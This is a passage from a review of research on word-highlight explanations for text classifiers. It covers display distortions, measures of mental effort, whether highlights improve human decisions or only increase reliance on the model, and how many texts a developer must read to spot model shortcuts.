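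With real readers, the bars eliminated the effect of word length, but the corrected colours replaced it with a different, equally distorting effect. The corrected colours also flattened the effect of presentation order. Schuff and colleagues count this as a success, but order had no significant effect with the ordinary highlights in that study, so there was little to correct. With both displays, people still judged a word by comparing it with the others in its sentence. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to prevent this because bars, unlike shades of red, have fixed limits.

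Another drawback of colour correction is that it gives different colours to words with the same score, so the display is accurate only for readers who make the predicted mistakes. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the influence of a word's own sentiment varies from person to person. If so, the program would have to learn each reader's habits. Bars are a simpler remedy, but the evidence supports using them against only one distortion.

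### Neighbouring words

In "New York", a model may give "New" a high score and "York" a low one. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) examined whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences. In one experiment, 64 people saw random scores, and in another, 36 saw SHAP scores from a fact-checking language model.

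When the scores were random, the score of the word to the left affected a word's importance rating in two opposite ways. If the two words formed a common phrase, the rating moved towards the left-hand word's score, so a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. If the two words didn't belong together, the rating moved away from that score, so a dark left-hand word made the rated word seem less important. The first effect disappeared when the rated word was very dark or very pale.

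The SHAP experiment also found both effects, but they came from the right-hand neighbour within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues think this may be because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict for a new display, and they present the study only as proof that such effects exist.

Both experiments confirmed the earlier effects of word length and presentation order. In the experiment with random scores, sentence length and a word's rank among the shades had no significant effect. Word length is now the best-established distortion, because it has appeared in two languages, with two attribution methods and with random scores.

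### Measuring mental effort

Readers could reduce some of these mistakes by comparing shades more carefully, but that would take more effort. Researchers can measure effort in several ways, but each measure is incomplete.

The most common measure of mental effort is the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which Hart and Staveland introduced in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, performance and frustration. In the full procedure, they also weight the six scales by how much each contributed to their workload. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that researchers often skip the weighting and use the raw index.

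A questionnaire can record only the effort that people noticed and still remember. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, compared questionnaires with a second task done alongside the main one. Twenty students read six pieces of code and could use a chatbot for three of them. As they read, a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button in response. The more attention the main task takes, the slower this response should be.

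Students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they could use the chatbot, but their NASA-TLX ratings didn't change. In the quiz after each piece of code, when the chatbot was no longer available, they were still 6.9% slower. The researchers left out periods when students were typing, because typing would also have slowed the button presses. Consulting a chatbot is more disruptive than looking at a highlight, so we can't infer much about highlights from the 11.2% slowdown. But the study gives good reason to doubt that people can report all the effort a display requires.

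A second task doesn't show whether the effort goes into the text or into the explanation. It also has to be difficult enough to compete for attention without overwhelming people. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), participants had to remember a pattern of dots while solving probability problems. The researchers found no difference in mental load between ways of presenting the problems, so they did not replicate an earlier result. They suggest adjusting the difficulty of the second task to each participant beforehand.

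Time on task is the easiest measure to collect because software can record it without interrupting people. But people may finish quickly because the explanation was clear or because they accepted the model's answer without checking it.

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. They can show whether a reader looked at the unhighlighted words at all, which questionnaires and response times cannot. A long look at one word is harder to interpret, because the reader may find the word informative or merely puzzling. Some researchers also record the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. White and colleagues point out that both kinds of equipment are expensive, need careful calibration and are sensitive to noise.

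The studies below measure mental effort by questionnaire, time taken or both, so they would miss any effort that people don't notice and that doesn't slow them down.

### Highlights on medical abstracts

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) measured readers' workload when using highlights in a realistic task. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. They worked on Epistemonikos, a website that doctors use to find medical evidence. A classifier suggested a type for each article and showed its confidence as a probability.

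The experts saw some abstracts as plain text. Others showed the classifier's attention weights as background colour, letter brightness or a horizontal bar under each word. These are the average NASA-TLX ratings, with standard deviations in brackets. Lower numbers mean less load.

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 46.1 (25) | 49.7 (27) | 27.8 (16) |
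| Background colour | 37.2 (27) | 42.4 (28) | 30.3 (25) |
| Letter brightness | 49.1 (31) | 54.3 (31) | 43.3 (28) |
| Bars | 48.5 (24) | 56.5 (25) | 49.4 (22) |

The workload scores are too uncertain to support Carvallo and colleagues' conclusion that background colour reduced the load while bars and letter brightness increased effort and frustration. If each of the five experts filled in the questionnaire once per display, the standard error of each average for mental demand is at least 11 points, while background colour and plain text differ by only 9. Having the same people use every display makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper reports no significance test for workload, and one expert with a different opinion could have changed the order of the displays.

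The experts also rated the highlights as not very useful. For systematic reviews, they gave background colour an average of 2.6 out of 5 and bars 1.8. They rated the classifier's probability as more useful, above 4 on average, whichever display accompanied it.

The scores may be part of the reason. They were attention weights from the model's last layer, and attention weights are a doubtful measure of importance, particularly when they come from that layer. The experts may have been right to find the highlights unhelpful, and better scores might have been more useful in the same display. The experts also already knew the plain version of the website, which may be why it frustrated them least.

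The bars did poorly in this study, where people reported how the display felt to use, but well in Schuff and colleagues' study, which measured whether word length distorted people's reading of the scores. The two results are compatible, because people can read a display accurately and still find it tiresome.

The layouts also differed. Schuff and colleagues used sentences of at most about 11 words and symbols, asked participants to rate only one of them, and gave the bars a separate area. Carvallo and colleagues placed bars under the words of entire abstracts, so readers looking for the important words had to compare dozens of bars across many lines, whereas a dark background stands out at a glance. For now, bars seem sensible for examining a sentence closely, and background colour for finding the relevant part of a long text.

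### What longer explanations cost

Adding to an explanation usually makes it slower to use, but some additions slow readers down much more than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this for explanations written as lists of rules. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, which nobody knew anything about beforehand. Participants used the rules to work out what a system would recommend, to check a recommendation, or to say whether changing one fact would make a difference.

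Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and each extra term in a rule's conclusion added about two, but these effects were statistically clear in only one of the two subject areas. A newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of conditions, added about six seconds in both. Repeating the same condition in more rules had no significant effect.

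Unexpectedly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out inside the rules than when it was named and defined on a separate line. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made the list harder to scan. If the same is true of highlights, marking two more words may take readers less effort than adding a second colour whose meaning they have to look up.

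The complexity of the rules had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects showed up in response time instead. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, leaving 52 to 70 of the 150 recruits in each experiment. Moderators with a queue to clear can't always take the extra seconds, so complexity might cause more mistakes at work than it did in these experiments.

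The kind of question mattered more than most changes to the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether a changed fact would alter the outcome than to work out the recommendation, and they got it wrong more often. A developer asks the same kind of question when wondering whether a prediction would stay the same without "3/10".

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to predict how much mental effort a chart takes to read. Their charts explained a model that predicts house prices from features such as the number of rooms. They counted visual chunks, the pieces a reader's eye divides a chart into. A curve with three turning points has four chunks. They asked 305 people to study and memorise charts of varying complexity, and used the reading times to work out how much time each kind of element adds. A bar took less time than a line graph showing the same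 straight-line relationship. The fitted formula explained about a third of the variation in reading time, so counting elements gives only a rough estimate for any one reader.

In Abdul and colleagues' main study, one group saw a simple bar chart, another saw a full set of curves, and the third saw a mixture with fewer and smoother curves. The full set took longest to read, and people remembered it least well. Yet all three groups reported the same mental effort, averaging 5.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect that everyone found the task so demanding that the scale left little room for differences. The questionnaire alone would not have shown that the full set of curves was harder to read and remember.

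But people who saw the simple chart gave the least accurate answers about how the predicted price would change if a feature changed, and those who saw the full curves gave the most accurate. Abdul and colleagues also required participants to pass a chart-reading test, and 398 of the 1,858 people who started the survey passed. Many people who receive explanations in practice would presumably have failed it.

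### When explanations seem to save effort

Several studies of tasks that didn't involve text found that explanations lowered the mental effort people reported. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, asked medical students to decide whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, and analysed answers from 246. Without an explanation, the median rating of mental effort was 6 out of 7, and students took 73 seconds on average. With an outline around the area that had mattered to the model, the closest equivalent to a highlight on text, the median rating fell to 2 and the average time to 35 seconds. With an explanation of how the model worked in general, the median rating was still 5.

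The students also got more answers right with the outline, but they may have saved time by relying on it too much. Herm acknowledges that a short time can be a sign of over-reliance. Each student saw only one image with each type of explanation, and the model was right about 96% of the time, so following its hints was usually safe. The study can't show how much effort people would need to notice a wrong hint.

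In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people tried to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg by adjusting the settings of a simulated egg cooker. With an explanation of which settings to change, average mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and effort fell from 64.3 to 57.7. Explanations given as bar charts, rules or written sentences worked about equally well.

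Everyone did the first three eggs without explanations and the next three with them, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The explanations also narrowed down the settings to try, which was part of the task. A highlight on a review gives the reader no such help unless the highlighted words happen to be the ones that matter.

Chakraborty and colleagues also report that the overall raw index didn't change, possibly because of how they calculated it. Participants rated their own performance 17 points higher. If the index treats a higher performance rating as more load, this increase cancels most of the falls in mental demand, effort and frustration. If the performance scale had been reversed and the other two ratings hadn't changed, the index would have fallen by about six points. Researchers who use NASA-TLX should report the separate scales as well as the total.

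Other results are mixed. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a paper on breast cancer care, cites an earlier study in which people reported similar mental effort whether they had explanations or only the AI's output. The 2025 paper concludes that short, clear explanations can reduce effort while overly complex ones increase it. This fits the experiments on explanation size, but how short an explanation can be depends on what the reader has to do with it.

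### Choosing a display

The first decision is how many words to mark. Marking five words makes a text quick to scan, but it hides how much of the total score the other words hold. A designer can measure this as the share of the total that belongs to the $k$ marked words:

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{marked}} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Suppose the three tokens of "3/10" have scores of 2, 1 and 2, and twenty other words have 0.05 each. Marking the three tokens covers 5 out of a total of 6, or 83%. In a lukewarm review with forty mild words at 0.1 each, marking five of them covers only 12.5%. Printing the percentage beside the text would warn the reader when the marked words make up little of the total, and would add only one number to read.

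*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) describes the same trade-off for explanations of house prices. Short explanations are easier to remember but less faithful than detailed ones. The paper proposes first teaching people a simple rule for typical cases, then adding only what changes in unusual ones. For example, each bathroom might add $17,000 to the price of most houses and a further $51,000 in large houses. A highlight could work similarly by showing the five darkest words and the percentage first, and the other words on request.

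The second decision is which unit of text to colour. In the toy model, "not" has a Shapley value of −2.0 and "good" has +0.5. If the display colours the words separately, readers may judge one against the other, with the distortions that Jacovi and colleagues found. Their results led them to question whether displays should colour single words at all. Colouring "not good" as one phrase with a score of −1.5 avoids this, but hides the fact that the two words have opposite effects. Colouring whole sentences hides more, because a sentence with one word at +3 and another at −3 has a total of zero and stays white, just like a sentence that had no effect on the prediction.

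Larger units also take up larger areas of colour. Longer words seem more important to readers than short ones of the same shade, so longer phrases might too, although neither study of highlights tested this. Using bars of equal width would be a reasonable precaution.

The designer also has to decide which score gets the darkest colour. Some displays give it to the highest-scoring word in each text. If the highest score is 0.40 in one review and 0.04 in another, both reviews contain a dark red word, and the reader can't tell that the second has no strong evidence. A fixed scale for all texts avoids this. Jacovi and colleagues used one for their SHAP scores, with full colour for 0.405, the highest value in their data. On that scale, the highest-scoring word in the second review would be so pale that many readers would see it as uncoloured. A fixed scale is still better for comparing texts,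 ideally with a visible minimum shade for any word with a nonzero score.

A scale that uses one colour for the size of a score hides its sign, so "not" and "good" both turn red. Two colours show the sign but give readers another rule to learn. Herm chose plain grey outlines for the X-rays, and mentions an earlier study in which the colours of a SHAP display confused people.

A team can test its own design with the method Schuff and colleagues used. The team puts random scores into the display, asks a few dozen of the intended readers to rate single words, and checks whether anything other than the scores predicts the ratings. The test requires no model, so the team can run it before choosing an attribution method.

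## Using highlights to decide a single case

Highlights might help a moderator judge a flagged comment correctly and quickly, or they might only make the moderator more willing to agree with the model. A badly designed experiment can't distinguish these effects.

### The comparisons a study needs

A sound study measures the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, people who see the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with highlights. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the highlights. Comparing them with the first two shows whether people and the model are more accurate together than either is alone.

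Many studies looked encouraging because they did not compare people using the model's help with the model alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In one, people guessed strangers' income categories with 65% accuracy alone and 73% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 75%. If the model is much more accurate than the people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation.

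Researchers also need to split the results by whether the model was right. A person's accuracy with help is

$$A = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases the model gets right, $a_{\text{right}}$ is the person's accuracy on those cases, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is their accuracy on the rest. Suppose highlights raise $a_{\text{right}}$ from 90% to 93% and lower $a_{\text{wrong}}$ from 60% to 50%. If the model is right half the time, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 71.5%. If it is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 88.5% to about 91%, and a researcher might report that highlights help. But the highlights have only made people agree with the model more often, whether it is right or wrong, and they would have scored 95% by copying it.

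Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. They found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured this from people's decisions instead of their opinions, and 20 of those used novices.

### Do people decide better?

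Four studies of highlights on text come close to the full design.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The model added up a weight for every word. The highlights used shades of blue to mark the ten words with the largest weights, but didn't show whether each word counted towards genuine or fake.

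Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, showed 48 Wikipedia comments to each of 480 people. Participants predicted what share of readers would call each comment toxic, choosing from four bands. The researchers included many comments that the model had got wrong, to see whether people could overrule it.

Bansal and colleagues used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, which people classified as positive or negative. About 100 people took part in each condition, and some conditions included LIME highlights. The researchers picked the reviews so that the model scored 84%, close to what people scored alone. Everyone who got help saw the model's confidence, so the study tested whether highlights helped beyond that.

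In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) had 30 people in a lab judge whether medical articles belonged to the topic a model had assigned. Each person judged 12 titles and abstracts shown with only the predicted topic, and 12 that also had coloured sentences and a confidence value. Half of the predictions were wrong.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with prediction | People with prediction and highlights |
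|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Toxic comments (four bands) | 54.4% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89%, with confidence | 88%, with confidence |
| Medical articles | Not tested | 50% | 60.0% | 63.1%, with confidence |

Highlights clearly raised people's accuracy only for the fake hotel reviews, where people alone did no better than chance and the model did far better. Telling people in one sentence that the model was about 87% accurate worked at least as well as the highlights, bringing their accuracy to 74.6%.

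The beer reviews are the best test, because people and the model were about equally accurate and made different mistakes. People who had the model's help were more accurate than either alone, which Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance. But that gain came from showing people the model's prediction and confidence, and adding highlights didn't increase it. The results for book reviews were similar, with a smaller gain from the model's help. The highlights don't seem to have failed because they were poor, since phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

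These studies could still have missed a small benefit. Carton and colleagues designed theirs to detect a change of five percentage points, so it could easily have missed a change of two. The study of medical articles had only 360 decisions per condition. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error on the three-point difference would be about seven points. And because the highlights and confidence values always appeared together, we can't tell which of them caused any effect.

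### When the model is wrong

Bansal and colleagues found that highlights for the predicted class tended to raise people's accuracy on beer reviews when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out. The same happened on a harder task, 20 logical reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The explanations for these questions were one- or two-sentence arguments, written by the researchers or adapted from the book. The researchers could produce a reasonable-sounding argument for a wrong answer, and people tended to accept it.

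One of the study's book reviews shows how a highlight can mislead. The model called it positive with 62.7% confidence, although the review ended negatively. If only the positive sentence near the start is highlighted, a reader can easily stop there. The researchers therefore tried an adaptive display, which also highlighted evidence for the other class whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the model's low-confidence predictions, as intended, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

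The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book, people with highlights scored 5% higher than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could have discovered early that the model made silly mistakes. If this is correct, over-reliance depends partly on whether people see the model fail. Moderators often don't see this, because nobody tells them which of their decisions were wrong.

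In the study of fake hotel reviews, people agreed with 78.7% of predictions when they saw the highlights. The model was right 87% of the time, so if their agreement had been unrelated to whether it was right, their accuracy would have been 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71.2%. They actually scored 72.5%. How often they agreed can therefore explain nearly all of their accuracy, leaving little to attribute to skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

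Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random, and people still agreed with 73.4% of predictions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and estimated that random highlights raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and real ones by 10, so most of the benefit came from the mere presence of colour. Participants did, however, agree with predictions significantly more often when the highlights were real. People were similarly uncritical about numbers. They trusted the model more when told it was right only 50% of the time than when told nothing.

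Carton and colleagues found no such rise in agreement. People agreed with about 53% of predictions with or without highlights, but this average combines two opposite changes. When the model predicted that a comment was toxic, highlights made people a little more likely to disagree, perhaps because they could see that the marked words were harmless. When it predicted that a comment was not toxic, the display highlighted little or nothing, and people rarely questioned this lack of evidence and became more likely to agree.

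Highlights had a similar effect on people who didn't see the prediction. The share of toxic comments they missed rose from 27.6% to 35.3%, while the share of harmless comments they called toxic fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted text and neglected the rest, which sometimes contained the abuse. This trade-off would suit a discussion forum whose moderators worry about deleting legitimate posts better than it would suit a site for children.

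### Speed and confidence

Highlights saved time for people judging whether comments were toxic, but only compared with seeing a prediction alone. People took 10.2 seconds per comment without help and 11.9 seconds with a prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights reduced this to 10.0 seconds. A company that shows predictions would save about half an hour per thousand comments by adding highlights. It would save almost as much by not showing predictions, and people without help were also slightly more accurate, though not significantly so.

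With medical articles, the highlights and confidence values increased the time people took from 105 to 120 seconds per article. Yet 11 of the 30 participants said in interviews that the highlights had helped them finish faster. Some participants used the features as a second opinion after making up their minds, and others first spent time working out whether to trust them.

Participants' confidence also rose, from 3.7 to 5.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, and their rating of how well they understood the system's predictions rose from 3.3 to 5.3. Their accuracy hardly changed, and they still agreed with nearly 60% of predictions, although only half were right. A team that asked its users whether they liked the highlights would get a very favourable answer and might adopt a display that makes people slower and more confident but hardly more accurate.

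The interviews with participants help to explain why accuracy didn't improve. The model had wrongly assigned an article about interviews with suicide survivors to the topic "mortality". Some participants agreed with the model because the text mentioned death, although the topic covers death rates in a population. Highlighting the sentences about death can't correct that mistake, because the reader has found the right sentences but misunderstood the topic. In other cases, people made the same error as the model for the same reason. They found a relevant keyword in a highlighted sentence and didn't notice that the sentence was about future research.

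### Evidence and written explanations

Another option is to show people the material they need to check the answer themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as its construction used. Participants could click to open two evidence documents without leaving the page. For each claim, they chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. The model was wrong about half of the claims.

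One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Participants cited the evidence for 68% of their decisions, more than anything else. Almost two-thirds of them opened both evidence documents for every claim, but the share was higher among those without a written explanation (83%) than among those with one (55% to 57%). Some readers therefore treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents.

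| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No written explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Participants relied on the verdict about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so they distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones much better than people did with the fake hotel reviews. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants also relied on the model more when it reported high certainty. Some wrote that they had caught mistakes by noticing that the explanation didn't match the documents.

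Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence protected people from over-reliance. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the study can't show how people would have done without it. The evidence could also mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents that contained statistics as more credible.

### When is checking worth the effort?

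In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) attribute over-reliance to how people weigh effort against benefit. People check an explanation if checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves and the stakes justify that effort. Otherwise they accept the model's answer, or ignore it and do the task.

A simple way to write this down is to let $q$ be the chance that the model is wrong, $d$ the chance that checking exposes the error, and $B$ the benefit to the person of correcting it. Checking is worthwhile if

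$$q\,d\,B > c_{\text{check}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{\text{check}} < c_{\text{task}}$$

where $c_{\text{check}}$ is the effort of checking the explanation and $c_{\text{task}}$ the effort of doing the whole task. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct review, and their model was wrong 16% of the time. If checking exposes half of its mistakes, it earns 0.16 × 0.5 × 5, or 0.4 cents per review. At the participants' average pay of $15.77 an hour, that is worth about one second of work. (A bonus for very high scores made the true incentive somewhat larger.) For someone with that little to gain, accepting a plausible highlight isn't foolish.

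The relevant benefit is the one to the person doing the checking. A wrongly deleted post may matter a great deal to its author but hardly at all to a moderator whose employer counts decisions per hour.

This account fits several results. Short reviews take about 17 seconds to judge, so checking a highlight saves little time, and highlights didn't improve accuracy. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake couldn't check anything, because knowing that a word had a large weight didn't help them decide. They followed the model more instead. In toxic comments, checking a highlighted insult takes a moment, but checking that an unmarked comment contains no insult means reading all of it, and people were less willing to do that.

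Evidence from fact-checking supports the part about effort. Warren and colleagues contrast their participants with those in earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of whom followed links to outside sources. Their own participants could open a document on the same page, which takes less effort than following a link, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The part about stakes gets less support, since their participants received £4.50 for taking part and still read the evidence.

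The LSAT questions and medical articles are harder to fit into this account. An LSAT question took about a minute, so an explanation that was quick to check should have reduced over-reliance, and it didn't. The arguments probably weren't quick to check, because finding the flaw in one takes the same reasoning as answering the question. But if researchers work out the effort of checking only after seeing the results, they can make the account fit any result. They need to measure that effort separately, for example by timing people who only check explanations. The medical articles show a different limitation, which is that checking also takes knowledge. People spent the extra time on them and still got no significant benefit.

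### Finding evidence in long texts

Most of the texts in these studies were short, which may be why highlights look fairly useless for deciding a case. Someone who can read the whole text in ten seconds doesn't need help finding the important part. A lawyer looking for a termination fee in a 6,000-word contract would need 25 minutes to read it all at 240 words a minute, but perhaps 20 seconds to read one highlighted clause. According to the cost–benefit account, highlights should be most useful here, because checking takes much less time than doing the task.

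Highlights help with only one of the two possible answers, however. If the model predicts that there is a fee and highlights the clause, the lawyer can confirm it at once. If it predicts that there is no fee, it has nothing to highlight, and the lawyer must either trust the prediction or read for 25 minutes. People judging whether comments were toxic had this problem even when the comments were only a few lines long, and it gets worse as the text gets longer.

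There is little direct evidence that highlights speed up decisions on long texts. They saved a small amount of time on toxic comments. In the study of medical articles, 16 of the 30 participants said that highlighted sentences changed what they read first or most carefully, yet the group as a whole took longer. That study also used abstracts, which are only a paragraph or two long. The argument for highlights in contracts or medical records is good, but it rests mostly on arithmetic like the lawyer's.

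Guo and colleagues provide a more general argument about when an explanation can improve decisions. A program computes the explanation from the text and the prediction. A perfect reader who already has both therefore learns nothing from it:

$$R(\text{text},\ \text{prediction},\ \text{explanation}) = R(\text{text},\ \text{prediction})$$

$R$ is the best average score anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. An explanation can help only because people don't use all the information in the text. Its potential is the gap between the best score possible from the text and the best score possible from the decisions people make without the explanation. If those scores are 95% and 85%, an explanation could add at most ten percentage points. If people already use nearly all the information, even a perfect explanation can help them only a little.

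Guo and colleagues estimated that highlights and similar examples each supplied between about a quarter and two-fifths of this missing information for the fake hotel reviews. For beer and book reviews, almost every type of explanation supplied close to none. These estimates match the experimental results, which Guo and colleagues already knew when they did the analysis. The seven-point gain from random highlights also fits, though awkwardly. The information people had failed to use was the model's prediction, and highlighting words at random was enough to make them use it.

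The lawyer's contract fits the argument better because the lawyer has the whole text but hasn't read it, so in practice a highlight tells them something they don't know. A highlight meant for finding evidence therefore has to mark the right clause, whether or not the model relied on it. Carton and colleagues found that highlighting words from a simple list of toxic terms worked about as well as highlights from their neural network. Faithfulness to the model matters when the reader wants to know whether the model had a bad reason for its prediction.

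A post can insult a group without using an offensive term, and no highlight can show what it implies. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with over 450 participants, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people written statements of the bias a post implied. Expert-written statements improved results by 7.2% on toxic posts that were hard to recognise, and machine-written ones improved them by 2.4%. The quality of the statements mattered, presumably because readers relied on them for something they hadn't worked out themselves.

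### When to show highlights

Highlights are worth showing for a single decision when the text is long, the answer depends on one or two passages, and the reader knows enough to judge those passages. For beer and book reviews, which are short, showing the prediction with its confidence worked just as well as showing highlights. When the prediction is worse than the reader's own judgement, as with the toxic comments, it is better to show neither the prediction nor the highlights.

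Decisions that a text contains nothing relevant need separate treatment. The team can state plainly on the display that the absence of colour is not evidence, and can have someone read a random sample of unmarked texts in full to find out how much the highlights miss. It can also ask people to answer before they see the model's advice. Carton and colleagues expect that this would reduce the prediction's influence, but it would also lose most of the time saved, so it makes sense only where avoiding mistakes matters more than saving time.

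Before adopting highlights, a team should compare them with showing only the prediction and confidence, using people who do the job and texts of the usual length. The test should include many cases that the model got wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, a random sample of 50 texts contains about one mistake, too few to show whether people catch them. The team can include extra mistakes and then use the formula for $A$ to adjust the result to the model's real error rate, though people who see many mistakes will probably be more suspicious than they would be at work. Highlights are worth having if they save time and people catch at least as many of the model's mistakes as they do without them.

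## Reviewing many explanations one by one

While a moderator reads a highlight to decide what to do about a single comment, a developer reads many to learn what the model relies on in general. Each text matters to the developer only as a sample of the thousands they won't read. What they learn depends on how many texts they read, how they choose them, and whether they recognise a fault when they see it.

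### How many texts it takes

Suppose a pattern occurs in a share $p$ of all texts, and the developer reads $n$ texts picked at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the pattern is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the pattern occurs in 1% of texts, a developer who reads 50 has a 39% chance of seeing it, and so will probably miss it. Patterns this rare occur in real data. Ebert and colleagues found that just over 1% of the test comments in a Wikipedia toxicity collection begin with "redirect talk:". Film ratings are much easier to find, because at least 12% of IMDB reviews contain one.

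One sighting is weak evidence, since a word's dark highlight may be peculiar to that text. The table shows how many random texts are needed for a 95% chance of at least one sighting and of at least three, and how long they take to read, assuming 30 seconds per text.

| Share of texts with the pattern | One sighting | Time | Three sightings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 texts | 12 minutes | 51 texts | 26 minutes |
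| 5% | 59 texts | 30 minutes | 124 texts | 1 hour |
| 1% | about 300 texts | 2.5 hours | about 630 texts | just over 5 hours |
| 0.3% | about 1,000 texts | over 8 hours | about 2,100 texts | 17.5 hours |

Even the last row matters in practice. In the experiment with actors' names, a shortcut in 0.3% of the training reviews changed many predictions.

Thirty seconds is probably optimistic. In *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022), two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text to look at the highlights and mark the words that deserved more or less weight. At that rate, every time in the table would double. The crowd workers who cleaned up a classifier for Ribeiro and colleagues took only about 22 seconds per explanation, but each explanation listed ten words.

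By the same formula, a developer who reads 50 random texts without seeing a pattern can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than about 6% of texts. In the IMDB test set, 6% is 1,500 reviews. For larger samples, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

### Seeing a pattern without noticing it

These figures assume that the developer notices the pattern every time. Let $d$ be the chance of noticing it in a text that contains it. The chance of finding it at least once falls to

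$$P = 1 - (1-pd)^n$$

$d$ depends partly on the attribution method. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) tested methods on 100 IMDB reviews that all contained a rating. Integrated Gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words in 78% of them, and plain gradients did so in 64%. In the remaining reviews, a reader who looked only at the top five words would have missed the rating.

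The value of $d$ also depends on the reader. If they recognise a highlighted rating as a problem one time in three, $d$ is 0.78 × 1/3, or 0.26. They would then need to read about 1,150 texts, which takes nearly ten hours, to have a 95% chance of noticing a 1% pattern at least once. The one in three is only an illustration, and the chance is probably lower at first and higher once the reader suspects a problem.

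### Choosing which texts to read

Only a random sample lets a developer estimate how common a pattern is. But random texts are mostly unremarkable, so developers often look elsewhere.

Many people start with the model's mistakes, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe two debugging studies that explained only wrong predictions. This can miss shortcuts, because a shortcut usually produces correct predictions on data from the same source. For example, the header word "Posting" was in 22% of the newsgroup posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the class "Atheism". If new posts follow the same pattern and the model always predicts "Atheism" when the word appears, only 0.22% of all posts will be mistakes containing "Posting". The classifier gets 6% of posts wrong, so these are less than 4% of its mistakes. About 11 of 50 random posts would contain the word, but only about two of 50 mistakes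 would. Mistakes are more useful when they come from a different source of texts, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

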